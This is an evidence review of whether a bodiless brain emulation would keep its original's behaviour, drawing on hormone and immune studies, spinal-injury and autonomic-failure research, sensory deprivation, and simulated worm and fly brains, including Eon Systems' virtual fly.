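The dose figures also show how an average can mislead. If half of a group of patients take 20 milligrams a day and half take 100, the Boston figures predict symptoms in about 10% of them, the average of 1.3% and 18.4%. If everyone takes the average dose of 60 milligrams, the figures predict symptoms in 4.6%. Similarly, if a person's cortisol occasionally rises very high, a copy with cortisol held at the person's average level could miss those extremes, which may be when the person acts most out of character.

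Some effects might survive in a copy even if its simulated cortisol were normal. In the animal experiments that Sofía-Avendaño-Lopez and colleagues review, weeks of high corticosterone, the rodent equivalent of cortisol, reduced the growth of new neurons and shrank the hippocampus, a region important for memory. A brain scan would record such changes, so a copy of someone who had taken high doses for years might keep part of the resulting low mood.

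### Depression during interferon treatment

Interferon-alpha is a protein that cells release when they detect a virus. Before better drugs arrived, doctors treated hepatitis C with months of interferon injections, usually together with the antiviral drug ribavirin. The treatment exposed patients to a strong immune signal that began on a known date, so researchers could assess their mood before and after.

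Depression was common. *Can Antidepressants Prevent Pegylated Interferon-α/Ribavirin-Associated Depression in Patients with Chronic Hepatitis C* reports mild to moderate depressive symptoms in about 70% of patients and major depression in 20–40%. *Nutrition, psychoneuroimmunology and depression* gives a similar range of 23–45% for major depressive episodes.

*The role of circulatory systemic environment in predicting interferon-alpha–induced depression* reports that 9 of 33 patients followed from the start of treatment became depressed, all between the eighth and twenty-fourth weeks. This delay suggests that the signal has to last for some time or that it sets off slower changes in the brain. The study had no placebo group, so some of the nine might have become depressed anyway, but 27% in six months is a high rate.

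Medical records show a much lower rate. *Recurrence of depressive disorders after interferon-induced depression* examined the records of 21,734 patients, after excluding 3,255 who had a recent history of depression or antidepressant treatment. Only 282, or 1.3%, received a new diagnosis of a depressive disorder during interferon treatment. Excluding the patients most at risk must have lowered the rate, and doctors probably missed or didn't record many cases. Even so, 1.3% is so far below 20–40% that the true rate in ordinary practice is hard to know. Of the 282 patients, 126 never fully recovered, so the effects of interferon sometimes outlasted the treatment.

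A copy with no immune signals would never become withdrawn because of an infection. For most people this would matter only a few days a year, and a natural infection usually produces much less interferon than those injections supplied. It would matter more for someone with a chronic inflammatory illness, because their family may have known them only with the illness.

Holding an immune signal at its average makes little sense for someone who is usually well. If the paramedic has flu for ten days a year, her average level of the immune signals that flu triggers is under 3% of the level on a sick day. The copy would have slightly raised immune signals all year and never behave as she did when she was ill.

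Records of the signal alone would not be enough either, because people differ in how sensitive they are to it. All 33 patients in that group received interferon, but only nine became depressed. Researchers have linked the risk of depression to variants of the genes for interleukin-6, an immune signal, and for the protein that clears serotonin, a neuromodulator. A faithful copy would need both the right amount of the signal and a model of the brain that reproduces the original's sensitivity to it.

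### A gut hormone and drinking

After a meal, cells in the gut release GLP-1, a hormone that helps control blood sugar and appetite. The drug semaglutide, sold as Wegovy to treat obesity, mimics this hormone. As more people took semaglutide to lose weight, some reported that they also wanted less alcohol.

Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025), in *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, tested semaglutide in 48 adults who had a drinking problem but were not seeking treatment. For nine weeks, half received low weekly doses of the drug and half a placebo. Before treatment and near its end, the researchers offered each person their favourite drink in a laboratory. Participants could earn money by delaying their first drink for up to 50 minutes, and then had two hours to drink as they liked.

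Among the 25 people with complete data, those on semaglutide drank less, with a standardised effect of −0.48, close to the benchmark of 0.5 for a large effect. In daily life they had fewer drinks on the days they drank and reported less craving. But they drank on as many days, and their average consumption per calendar day did not fall significantly. In the laboratory, they were as likely as the placebo group to start drinking and waited about as long to do so. The drug therefore seems to have reduced how much people drank once they started, with little effect on whether they started.

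*Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder* (Klausen, Justesen and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and longer trial of 108 patients who had obesity and wanted treatment for their drinking. All were offered cognitive behavioural therapy. After 26 weeks, the share of days on which patients drank heavily had fallen by 41.1 percentage points with semaglutide and 26.4 with placebo. Adjusting for how much patients drank at the start reduced the difference to 13.7 points, or about four days a month, which is a moderate effect (0.57 standard deviations). A blood marker of alcohol use also fell in the semaglutide group and stayed the same in the placebo group, so the result doesn't depend only on patients' own reports.

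The trial leaves some doubt about how the drug worked. The patients wore blindfolds and headphones during injections so that they couldn't identify the drug by its injector pen. But 57% of those on semaglutide had nausea, compared with 7% on placebo, so many may have guessed what they were taking. Patients who lost more weight also tended to cut down more on heavy drinking. Klausen and colleagues cite animal experiments in which these drugs reduced drinking only when they could act on GLP-1 receptors in the brain, which supports a direct effect on the brain.

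Other trials have had mixed results. *Searching for New Pharmacological Treatments of Alcohol Use Disorder (AUD)* describes an earlier trial of exenatide, another drug that imitates GLP-1, which only 58 of 127 patients completed. The trial found no overall reduction in heavy drinking days, though patients with obesity seemed to drink less.

A trial of semaglutide tablets in 50 adults failed on its main measure, which was how much craving patients reported after holding and smelling their favourite drink for three minutes (Psychiatric News, *Oral Semaglutide Shows Promise for Reducing Alcohol Consumption*, 2026). But AJMC's *Can Oral Semaglutide Reduce Heavy Drinking in Alcohol Use Disorder?* (2026) reports that the patients on semaglutide had fewer heavy drinking days and less craving in daily life. Weight change did not differ significantly between the groups, so weight loss probably doesn't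 explain the whole effect on drinking. AJMC adds that patients on placebo were more likely to guess their treatment correctly, which could have influenced what they reported.

Semaglutide's effect on smoking has not been replicated so far. In the trial by Hendershot and colleagues, 13 participants smoked, and those on semaglutide cut down more. The trial by Klausen and colleagues included 31 smokers and found no clear difference.

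There is fairly good evidence that a hormone-like drug can change a long-standing habit in people with both obesity and a drinking problem. If the paramedic had started semaglutide a year before her scan and lost interest in wine, a copy without the drug might want wine again. Giving the copy a constant, average level of the drug would work well, because semaglutide stays in the body so long that weekly injections keep its level fairly steady.

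The trials are weaker evidence about the body's own GLP-1, which breaks down within minutes. They show what happens when people get much more of the signal than usual, and removing the normal amount might not have the opposite effect. The brain also makes some GLP-1, so a copy without a gut might not lose the signal completely.

### Testosterone, cortisol and economic choices

Small experiments, with between 24 and 118 participants, have suggested that testosterone makes people more willing to take risks, more competitive, and either more or less generous, depending on the study. Dreber, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the effects of single-dose intranasal testosterone on economic preferences*, ran a similar experiment with 1,000 men aged 18 to 45.

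Half of the men put a testosterone gel in their noses and half used a placebo gel. The dose raises testosterone in the blood by 60–80%. Half an hour later, the men started tasks with real money. In the ultimatum game, for example, one player proposes how to split $10, and the other can accept the split or reject it, which leaves both with nothing. Other tasks measured trust, generosity, competitiveness and attitudes to risk and loss.

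Dreber and colleagues found no effect of testosterone in any of their nine main tests. In the ultimatum game, men given testosterone offered about 5 cents more, with a 95% confidence interval from 9 cents less to 19 cents more. The eight simplest tests gave strong evidence against any effect in the predicted direction larger than about 0.15 to 0.26 standard deviations, depending on the task. The researchers had published their plans before they looked at the data, so they could not have picked out a favourable result afterwards.

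Lasting differences in testosterone don't seem to matter much for these choices either. *No evidence for an association of testosterone and cortisol hair concentrations* estimated three months of hormone exposure from the hair of 1,002 young adults and found no link with how they played similar games. Dreber and colleagues also found that a four-week treatment had no clear effect on the economic choices of 200 postmenopausal women.

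The evidence on how cortisol affects risk-taking is conflicting. In *Cortisol shifts financial risk preferences* (2014), Kandasamy and colleagues gave 36 volunteers cortisol or a placebo for eight days. The cortisol treatment raised levels of the hormone by about 69%. It hardly changed the volunteers' choices between gambles at first, but by the end they had become more cautious. *Cortisol and testosterone increase financial risk taking and may destabilize markets* (Cueva and colleagues, 2015) reported that young men invested more in risky assets after a shorter treatment. Both experiments were small. Dreber and colleagues found no association between men's cortisol before treatment and their attitudes to risk and loss, but they relied on a single saliva sample, which is a poor guide to a person's usual level.

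For decisions like these, a copy with testosterone held at the original's average would probably behave much as the original did, so engineers wouldn't need to model every hourly change. The trial doesn't support leaving testosterone out, because the men on placebo still had their own. It also can't rule out effects of testosterone before birth or during puberty, but a scan could record any that changed the structure of the adult brain.

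### Hunger and the parole judges

In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (2011), Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso analysed 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, mostly on prisoners' requests for parole. The judges stopped for food twice a day. They granted about 65% of requests at the start of the day and after each break, but almost none by the end of each session. Many people have cited the study as proof that hungry judges are harsh.

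Danziger and colleagues recorded when the judges took meal breaks, not how hungry they were, and the cases did not come up in random order. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard replied in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions* (2011) that prisoners without lawyers usually came last in a session. Those prisoners won 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with lawyers. Danziger and colleagues answered that the pattern remained when they accounted for whether a prisoner had a lawyer.

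*The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (Glöckner, 2016) gives another possible cause. Favourable rulings took longer than unfavourable ones, about seven minutes instead of five, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will hear more of the cases that are likely to fail. Glöckner's simulations showed that this alone could produce part of the decline. The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. If missing a snack could take anyone's leniency from 65% to nearly zero, the effects of hunger would be obvious in every workplace.

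If the original interpretation were correct and hunger made judges harsher, a copied judge who never got hungry would free far more prisoners than the living judge. The study is too weak to support that prediction, and a copy might fail to reproduce the pattern because it heard its cases in a different order.

Evidence about hunger and temper is more modest but more believable. In *Hangry in the field* (2022), Swami and colleagues asked 64 people about their hunger and mood five times a day for three weeks. People reported more anger and irritability when they were hungrier. The researchers didn't control when anyone ate, and a bad day can cause both a missed lunch and a bad mood. They also measured feelings, not behaviour, and a paramedic can be irritable without snapping at anyone. The paramedic's curtness after a missed lunch is plausible, but measuring how strongly hunger affects her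 would require records of her own meals and behaviour.

### Speeding up a mouse's heart

Fear makes the heart beat faster. Hsueh, Chen and colleagues tested whether a faster heartbeat can also make an animal more fearful in *Cardiogenic control of affective behavioural state* (2023). They used a virus to add a light-sensitive protein to the heart muscle of mice. Each mouse then wore a small vest with a light that shone through its skin, and every flash triggered a heartbeat. The researchers could make the heart beat at 900 beats a minute in half-second bursts, without drugs or heart surgery.

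The bursts themselves did not seem to bother the mice. When the light worked on only one side of a box, the mice spent equal time on both sides. But in a raised maze, mice with racing hearts spent less time than other mice on the exposed arms, where mice are normally wary. They also avoided the middle of an open space.

In another test, thirsty mice pressed a lever for water. Mice with racing hearts pressed as often as the others while the lever was safe. When 10% of presses gave a mild shock, the mice with racing hearts pressed less, and three of the eight stopped before the session ended. The other mice slowed down only when the researchers raised that to 30%. Pacing the heart at 660 beats a minute, within the normal range, made no difference in the maze or the open space.

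The fast heartbeat increased activity in the insula, a brain region involved in sensing the body's inner condition (interoception). When the researchers suppressed activity in part of the insula, the racing heart affected behaviour less. This is good evidence that the racing heart changed behaviour through the brain, and not only by making the mice weaker.

The groups were small, with 16 mice each in the maze and eight in the lever test. Imposing a heartbeat on the lower chambers of the heart also changes more than its speed, and can briefly lower blood pressure, for example. Human hearts race for many harmless reasons, such as climbing stairs, and people may learn to discount the feeling. The experiment is strong evidence that a heartbeat can affect caution in mice, but weaker evidence about how much it does so in people.

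It has an awkward implication for a copy. If fear speeds up the heart and the faster heartbeat adds to the fear, the body acts as an amplifier. Suppose that a threat alone produces fear s, and that the heart feeds back a fraction g of whatever fear f there is:

f = s + gf,  so  f = s / (1 − g)

If g were 0.2, the total fear would be 25% greater than the threat alone would produce. A copy with no heartbeat, or with one fixed at 70 beats a minute, would lack this extra fear. It might act like the paramedic in an interview or at a desk but enter a burning building that she would have stayed out of. Nobody has measured g in a person, and it may be close to zero for some people. To restore the extra fear, engineers would need to simulate a heart that reacts to the copy's fear, which a recording of the paramedic's heartbeat would not do.

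### Brief changes and lasting ones

Large, long-lasting changes in the body had the clearest effects on human behaviour, such as when patients took several times their body's normal output of corticosteroids for days or weeks, or had interferon or semaglutide for months. The clearest example of a change that didn't affect behaviour was a moderate rise in testosterone lasting a couple of hours. This fits the idea that a copy could do without some of the body's small daily fluctuations but would need the right long-term levels.

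The comparison is flawed because the studies differ in much more than duration. They used different chemicals and measured different kinds of behaviour. A dose of testosterone that doesn't affect how someone splits $10 might still affect how they respond to an insult, and Dreber and colleagues note that smaller experiments with the same dose found effects on aggression. The cortisol experiment by Kandasamy and colleagues comes closer to a fair comparison, because the same people took the same hormone throughout and their behaviour changed only after several days, but it had just 36 volunteers.

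The mice don't fit any simple rule about time, because their hearts raced for minutes and their behaviour changed at once. The effect depended on whether their heart rate went above the normal range and whether their surroundings were dangerous. Engineers would therefore have to test a copy under threat as well as at rest to learn which fluctuations they could safely ignore.

### Losing every signal at once

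Each of these studies added or changed a single signal in a person or animal whose other organs kept working. A copy without a body would lose cortisol, testosterone, gut hormones, immune signals and heartbeat all at once. Adding up the separate effects might not predict the result, because some losses could cancel out and others could make each other worse.

Organs also adjust to one another. If someone takes corticosteroids for months, their adrenal glands reduce their own output, and stopping the drug suddenly can make the person seriously ill. A copied brain would be adapted to a lifetime of signals from a particular body. Even if normal variation in each signal had only a small effect, losing all of them at once, which has never happened to a living person, could change the copy's behaviour a great deal.

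## How people behave when the brain loses contact with the body

Some people lose a large share of the signals their brain gets from their body. A broken neck can cut off most feeling below the shoulders, and a rare nerve disease can stop the heart from racing in fear. These people are the closest comparison to a copied brain with no body. If the paramedic's temper depends on a pounding heart and a tight stomach, people who lose those feelings should change too.

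### Damasio's somatic markers

Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis predicts that people whose brains lose contact with the body will also make worse decisions. The critical review *The somatic marker hypothesis* (Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence, 2006) traces the idea to patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, part of the frontal lobes above the eye sockets. One patient, known as EVR, lost this area on both sides because of a brain tumour. He still did well on tests of reasoning, memory and social knowledge, but he couldn't plan ahead and kept choosing unsuitable friends and business partners. Patients like him also had trouble expressing emotion and experiencing feelings, and Damasio suspected that this caused their bad decisions.

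In Damasio's account, people learn to associate each kind of choice with the bodily reaction that followed it. When they later consider a similar choice, part of that reaction returns, perhaps as a sinking stomach or sweaty palms. This "somatic marker," which they may not notice, steers them away from bad options early, so they only have to think carefully about the rest.

An emotional reaction can follow two routes. In the "body loop", the brain changes the state of the body and then senses the change. In the "as-if loop", the brain represents the change it expects without changing the body. The as-if loop lies entirely within the brain, so a good enough scan would capture it, and a copy without a body would lose only the body loop.

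### The Iowa Gambling Task

Damasio's group at the University of Iowa developed a card game to study these decisions. Players start with $2,000 in play money and choose cards from four decks, trying to win as much as they can. Every card pays something, but some also carry a loss. The game ends after 100 cards, though nobody tells the players this. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* gives a card-by-card list of the payoffs, which work out as follows for the first ten cards in each deck:

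| Deck | Gain per card | Losses in ten cards | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | five, from $150 to $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | one of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | five of $50 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | one of $250 | +$250 |

Decks A and B look attractive because they pay twice as much per card as C and D. But ten cards from A or B pay $1,000 and cost $1,250, while ten from C or D pay $500 and cost $250.

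In the best-known experiment, reported in *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), ten healthy people and six patients with frontal brain damage played the card game while sensors measured small changes in their sweating. The researchers paused the game after 20 cards, and then after every ten, to ask players what they thought was going on.

Before healthy players could say which decks were bad, they began to prefer the good decks and to sweat more in the seconds before taking a card from a bad one. On average, they had a hunch by about the 50th card and a clear understanding by about the 80th. The patients sweated after wins and losses but not before risky choices, and they kept choosing the bad decks. Dunn and colleagues report that three of the six patients worked out which decks were bad and still chose badly.

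If the patients failed because they lacked bodily signals, a copy without a body might also know that a choice was bad and make it anyway. But the patients had brain damage and working bodies, and such a copy would have neither.

### What the players knew

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, doubted that healthy players were relying on unconscious signals. They had 40 students play the game. Half answered the original open-ended questions. The other half answered much more detailed questions, in which they rated each deck, estimated its average result and named the one deck they would pick if they had to stay with it.

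After only 20 cards, most of the students who got the detailed questions could identify one of the two decks that had served them best so far. Their answers favored the best decks more reliably than their choices did. Almost everyone who chose well could also give estimates that justified the choice. The sweating may therefore result from what players already know, but Maia and McClelland did not measure sweating, so they could not show which came first.

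Another possible explanation for the patients' choices is that they had trouble giving up a deck that had paid well at first. Deck B pays $100 a card for several cards before its first loss. Fellows and Farah tested this explanation by reordering the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked good at the start. Patients with the same kind of brain damage then played about as well as healthy people.

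In *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues reply that the markers need to be emotional, but not unconscious. This would explain why some patients know the right answer and still choose the wrong one. They add that dropping a bad habit requires an emotional "stop" signal. Dunn and colleagues consider this position a retreat from the group's earlier emphasis on unconscious signals, and say it makes the hypothesis hard to distinguish from other theories of decision-making.

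Other results weaken the link between sweating and good choices. In a study of 96 students that Dunn and colleagues review, only the best third of players sweated more before bad choices, but the middle third also learned to avoid the bad decks. Poor play isn't a clear sign of missing markers either. Moore, Naragon-Gainey and colleagues (2025), in *The Level and Nature of Impairment on the Iowa Gambling Task*, cite a study in which stroke patients with damage to the cerebellum also did badly.

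### Playing without bodily feedback

A more direct test is to give the game to people with intact brains who have lost signals from the body. In *Decision making in patients with spinal cord damage*, North and O'Carroll (2001) tested people with complete spinal injuries at the sixth vertebra of the neck. These patients did not differ significantly from healthy people in the cards they chose or the money they ended up with.

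Pure autonomic failure usually begins in middle age and destroys the nerves through which the brain adjusts heartbeat, blood pressure and sweating, so a patient can receive terrible news without a racing heart. In *Social and motivational functioning is not critically dependent on feedback*, Heims and colleagues (2004) found that patients with this disease played the gambling game normally. According to Dunn and colleagues, the six patients chose the good decks significantly more often than healthy people did.

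The patients were also as good as healthy people at recognising facial expressions, working out what others were thinking and making social judgements. They did worse only on a test of attributing emotions. Heims and colleagues suggest that the habits people have already formed may protect them if they fall ill late in life. A copy of an adult would start with such habits too.

*Cognitive functioning in orthostatic hypotension due to pure autonomic failure* (Heims, Critchley and colleagues, 2006), a larger study of these patients, did find problems with thinking. Among the 14 tested, the most common difficulties were with speed, attention and planning. The likely cause is low blood pressure, which reduces the supply of blood to the brain. A copy needs no blood supply, so it would not have this problem. But Heims and colleagues think the missing bodily arousal may also have contributed to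 these difficulties.

One result supports Damasio. Twenty people with peripheral neuropathy, which damages the nerves that carry signals from the body, played slightly worse than healthy people. However, the study had appeared only as conference abstracts when Dunn and colleagues wrote their review.

Damasio's supporters can explain the normal results by saying that the patients used the as-if loop or their remaining bodily signals. Dunn and colleagues object that this makes the hypothesis almost impossible to disprove. Either good decisions don't need somatic markers, or an adult brain can produce them without much help from the body. Both possibilities make it more likely that a copy would behave like the original.

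The as-if loop might not last indefinitely. Dunn and colleagues describe brain scans of 15 people with pure autonomic failure, who had less grey matter than usual in the insula and the anterior cingulate, two regions that help represent the state of the body. If lack of use caused the loss, a copy that could learn and change might also slowly lose its ability to represent the state of a body. Low blood pressure could also have caused the loss, and scans taken at one time can't distinguish between these causes.

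### Anger after spinal injury

For *Some Effects of Spinal Cord Lesions on Experienced Emotional Feelings* (1966), Hohmann, a psychologist who was himself paraplegic, interviewed 25 men with spinal injuries and asked them directly about anger. The men had lived with their injuries for 2 to 17 years. There were five men for each of five levels of injury, from the neck to the base of the spine.

Of the 25 men, 20 said they felt less anger than before the injury, 18 less fear and 24 less sexual excitement. All ten with injuries in the neck or upper chest said they felt less of all three. But 23 of the men had become more sentimental, and were quicker to cry at a film or get choked up when saying goodbye.

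Feeling less anger did not always make the men act less angrily. One man who used to have a hot temper said he now got "thinking mad, not shaking mad". Another still yelled and swore when he saw an injustice, because he had learned that people would otherwise take advantage of him, but said the anger lacked its old heat. Hohmann suggests that such outbursts are learned and can continue with little feeling. If so, the paramedic's copy might still snap at relatives without feeling very angry.

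Other men did behave differently. One who used to hit people without stopping to argue now took time to think first. But paralysis gives a man other reasons to avoid a fight, and several of the men thought they had become more mature or more cautious.

In *Spinal Cord Lesions, Peripheral Feedback, and Intensities of Emotional Feelings* (1991), Bermond, Nieuwenhuyse and colleagues repeated the study with 37 patients and a stricter method. They asked each patient to recall two frightening events with similar causes and personal importance, one from before the injury and one from after it. The patient then picked the statements that applied to each event from a list. Some statements described bodily sensations, such as shaky hands, and others described thoughts and urges. The researchers did the same for anger.

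Among the 23 patients who could recall two comparable frightening events, the average score for fearful thoughts and urges rose from 10.8 before the injury to 13.1 after it. The score for bodily sensations stayed at 7.6. Neither score changed significantly for anger. Patients with higher injuries had lost more of the bodily sensations of fear, but their fearful thoughts and urges had not weakened along with those sensations. When patients rated how their emotions had changed, their ratings on most scales tended towards stronger feelings, even among the 14 with neck injuries.

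Bermond and colleagues point out that Hohmann asked for an especially memorable emotional event from before the injury and then for a comparable one from afterwards, which could make the earlier feelings seem stronger. Hohmann was also testing his own theory on men he knew well. In the 1991 study, about a fifth of the patients changed their minds about their own emotions when the researchers explained at the end that most theories expect bodily feedback to strengthen emotion. Neither study reliably measures how much anyone's feelings had changed.

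Later work hasn't settled the matter. *Contribution of Interoceptive Information to Emotional Processing* (Lucci, Sablone and Nista, 2016) describes an experiment in which people with complete spinal injuries recognised emotional faces normally but had difficulty judging their own feelings about frightening and angry scenes. *The Sense of the Body in Individuals with Spinal Cord Injury* (Lenggenhager, Pazzaglia and colleagues, 2012) found that 30 patients felt more detached from their bodies than 16 healthy people did.

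The evidence suggests that people can still be afraid or angry after losing much of the bodily reaction, though perhaps less intensely. A recent review, *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, goes further and calls the evidence against an important role for bodily responses in emotion "rather overwhelming". That seems too strong, given the findings above and the mice that grew more cautious when researchers sped up their hearts.

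### Locked-in syndrome

In locked-in syndrome, damage to the brainstem paralyses almost every muscle, often sparing only some eye movements. The person remains conscious and can often still feel their body, because signals from it still reach the brain.

Many people with the condition report a surprisingly good life. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* describes a survey of 65 of them, in which 72% said they were happy and 82% were satisfied with their personal relationships. However, 40% were dissatisfied with their participation in social life, 58% would not want doctors to resuscitate them if their heart stopped, and 7% wished for euthanasia.

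*Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome* (Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues, 2015) surveyed 39 people in 2007 and again in 2013. Nearly three-quarters said their quality of life had stayed the same or improved. Such surveys miss people who have died or can't answer, so they may make the condition look better than it is. Still, *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* (Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama, 2023) concludes that patients' quality of life is better than relatives and carers tend to assume.

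These surveys measured wellbeing, so they can't show whether people stayed as patient or cautious as before. They are evidence against the assumption that a copy unable to move would be miserable and therefore behave unlike the original. A copy that could still talk to its family might cope fairly well.

### When the senses go quiet

Sensory deprivation has a more obvious effect on behaviour. Governments worried about brainwashing funded many experiments on it in the 1950s and 1960s. Volunteers who spent up to seven days with very little to see, hear or touch became more suggestible, according to *Psychological factors in exceptional, extreme and torturous environments*.

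Much shorter periods can also affect people. *Psychotic-Like Experiences and Their Cognitive Appraisal Under Short-Term Sensory Deprivation* (Daniel, Lovatt and Mason, 2014) compared 18 people who were prone to hallucinations with 18 who were not. Both groups had slightly more perceptual distortions and took less pleasure in things when they sat in a secluded office, and the effects grew when the researchers also cut off light and sound. The distortions increased more in the hallucination-prone group. A follow-up, *Predicting Psychotic-Like Experiences during Sensory Deprivation*, found that proneness to hallucinations predicted people's reactions better than anxiety did. People therefore kept some individual differences even in these conditions.

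Longer periods of reduced stimulation can lead to depressive symptoms and loss of motivation within days or weeks, according to *Sensory Deprivation and the Brain*. Some of that evidence comes from prisoners, hospital patients and polar researchers, who may have had other reasons to feel low.

A copy running with no input would probably soon stop behaving like the original. Giving it a virtual room, with things to look at and people to talk to, should prevent much of this. The findings on suggestibility are more worrying, because an operator who wanted to change a copy's loyalties could cut off its senses first.

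### The signals that remained

Most of these people seem to have kept much of their personality and changed mainly in how strongly they felt some emotions. But the evidence is indirect, because none of the studies measured anyone's character before the injury or illness. The gambling studies compared patients with healthy strangers. If a neck injury had made the paramedic much calmer, she could still have scored in the normal range.

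Everyone in these studies still had blood carrying hormones and nutrients to the brain. In people with spinal injuries, the vagus nerve also carried signals from the internal organs. North and O'Carroll suggest that these routes may influence decisions at least as much as the spinal cord does. A copy with accurate blood chemistry but few nerve signals from its body would be in a similar position to these patients. A copy with neither would be unlike anyone researchers have studied. Engineers who could simulate only one of the two should probably choose the blood, since corticosteroids and interferon can change behaviour sharply.

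The patients had also formed their dispositions while their bodies worked normally, as a copied adult would have, but the patients had had time to adjust. Everyone in the studies by Hohmann and by Bermond and colleagues had been injured more than a year earlier, and Dunn and colleagues think spinal patients might have played the gambling game worse straight after their injuries. A new copy would be more like a patient who had just been injured.

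These studies also can't show how long a person's dispositions would last without a body. The longest any man in Hohmann's group had been injured was 17 years, and one of Hanson's typical fast copies would do 17 years of thinking in about six days.

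## What simulated worm and fly brains show

Patients who have lost contact with their bodies still have living brains, so studying them can't show what happens when a program replaces a brain. Researchers have built neuron-by-neuron models from complete wiring maps only for very small animals. They use these models to test how much behaviour a program can reproduce from the wiring alone.

The simplest of these animals is *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm with 302 neurons. Biologists published its first wiring map in 1986, and about ten maps now exist. Zanichelli and colleagues report that programs that simulate the worm's neurons, body and surroundings together can reproduce some basic behaviours. But a map of synapses leaves out many of the worm's signals. In *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2016), Bentley, Branicky and colleagues traced two families of chemical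 signal that act mostly outside the synapses: monoamines (which include dopamine and serotonin) and neuropeptides (short chains of amino acids).

Zebrafish larvae are transparent, so researchers can watch activity in about 80% of a larva's brain. Most zebrafish models cover one circuit at a time, such as the one that makes a fish swim along with moving scenery. The most complete models are of the fruit fly.

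### The simplest model of a fly's brain

*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of 127,400 neurons from the brain of one adult female fly. The model uses the FlyWire connectome, which gives the number of synapses between each pair of neurons. Software had predicted from images of the brain which chemical each neuron releases, and so whether it excites or inhibits the neurons it connects to.

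The model treats every neuron as the same simple device. Input pushes its voltage v up or down, the voltage leaks back towards its resting level, and the neuron fires when v reaches a threshold. Two equations describe this:

T dv/dt = g − (v − v_rest),  τ dg/dt = −g

Here g is the input, which fades with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds. T sets the speed of the leak and is 20 milliseconds. When a neuron fires, it changes g in each neuron it contacts by nW, where n is the number of synapses between them. The change is positive if the firing neuron is excitatory and negative if it is inhibitory.

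The strength of a single synapse, W, is the same throughout the brain. It is the only number that Shiu and colleagues adjusted themselves, and they settled on 0.275 millivolts. A neuron fires when its voltage reaches a threshold 7 millivolts above the resting level. With these values, about 160 excitatory synapses would have to be active at once to make a resting neuron fire.

Shiu and colleagues chose W so that strong activity in the fly's sugar-sensing neurons would produce about 80% of the maximum firing in MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's feeding tube. The model's response to sugar is therefore partly built in, but it also depends on the fly's wiring. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, sugar activated MN9 in only one of 100 simulations, compared with every simulation that used the correct strengths.

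### Checking the predictions in living flies

The largest test covered 106 types of neuron. Shiu and colleagues bred flies in which light would switch on one type at a time, and watched whether each fly extended its feeding tube. The model predicted that 11 types would cause this, and ten of them did. Four of the other 95 types also did, contrary to the model's prediction.

The model was therefore right about 101 of 106 types, or 95%. Always guessing "no response" would have been right for 92 of them, or 87%, because most types have no effect on feeding. The model's value is clearer from the 14 types that did have an effect. It found ten of them, with only one false alarm.

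The model predicted that one group of taste neurons, which respond to low levels of salt, would suppress feeding except when the fly tasted very strong sugar. Researchers had thought these neurons helped attract flies to food, but experiments confirmed both the suppression and the exception.

Shiu and colleagues then used the same model, with the same value of W, to study how flies clean their antennae. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate that neuron, and recordings from living flies matched this prediction. The direct synapse counts alone might not have suggested this difference, which arises in the model because three inhibitory neurons block the second group.

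Of the model's 164 predictions, 91% agreed with experiments. Excluding the 106 feeding tests, where "no response" was usually the right answer, 84% agreed. That is impressive for a model with one adjustable number, but almost all the predictions are about which neurons take part in two simple reflexes.

The model missed the role of an inhibitory cell type called Phantom, probably because every simulated neuron is silent until something stimulates it, and inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. The model also missed the role of a type called Usnea. When Shiu and colleagues blocked a gene that Usnea needs to make neuropeptides, flies behaved as if Usnea had been silent. Usnea therefore seems to rely on chemical signals that the model leaves out.

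The model also doesn't simulate hunger. A real fly extends its feeding tube more readily when it hasn't eaten, partly because hunger changes how its sugar-sensing neurons respond. To reproduce this effect in the model, someone has to increase the activity of those neurons by hand.

### Eon Systems' virtual fly

In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards slices of banana, stops to clean its antennae and then feeds. The company's chief executive called it "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy" (Andregg, 2026, *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*).

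That figure matches the share of correct predictions in the 2024 study, which had no virtual body. In a post quoted in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross wrote that the 2024 model predicted motor behaviour "at 95% accuracy", a figure that probably comes from the test of 106 cell types. Futurism then described the 95% as accuracy in predicting the behaviour of "the simulated fly". Neither number measures how closely the fly in the video behaves like a living one.

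Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how the demonstration works. The program repeats four steps every 15 milliseconds:

1. Events in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activate the matching sensory neurons.
2. The brain model from the 2024 study calculates how other neurons respond.
3. The program reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, and turns it into instructions such as "turn" or "groom".
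4. Ready-made routines carry out the instructions, which changes what the fly senses next.

A living fly has more than 1,000 of these command neurons. About 15,000 neurons in its nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord, turn their commands into leg movements. The demonstration has no nerve cord. Engineers had already trained the routines to imitate real flies, and Eon's staff chose by hand how strongly each command neuron affected the body. The video also shows activity in a model of the fly's visual system, but Eon calls this somewhat "decorative" because it has little effect on what the simulated fly does.

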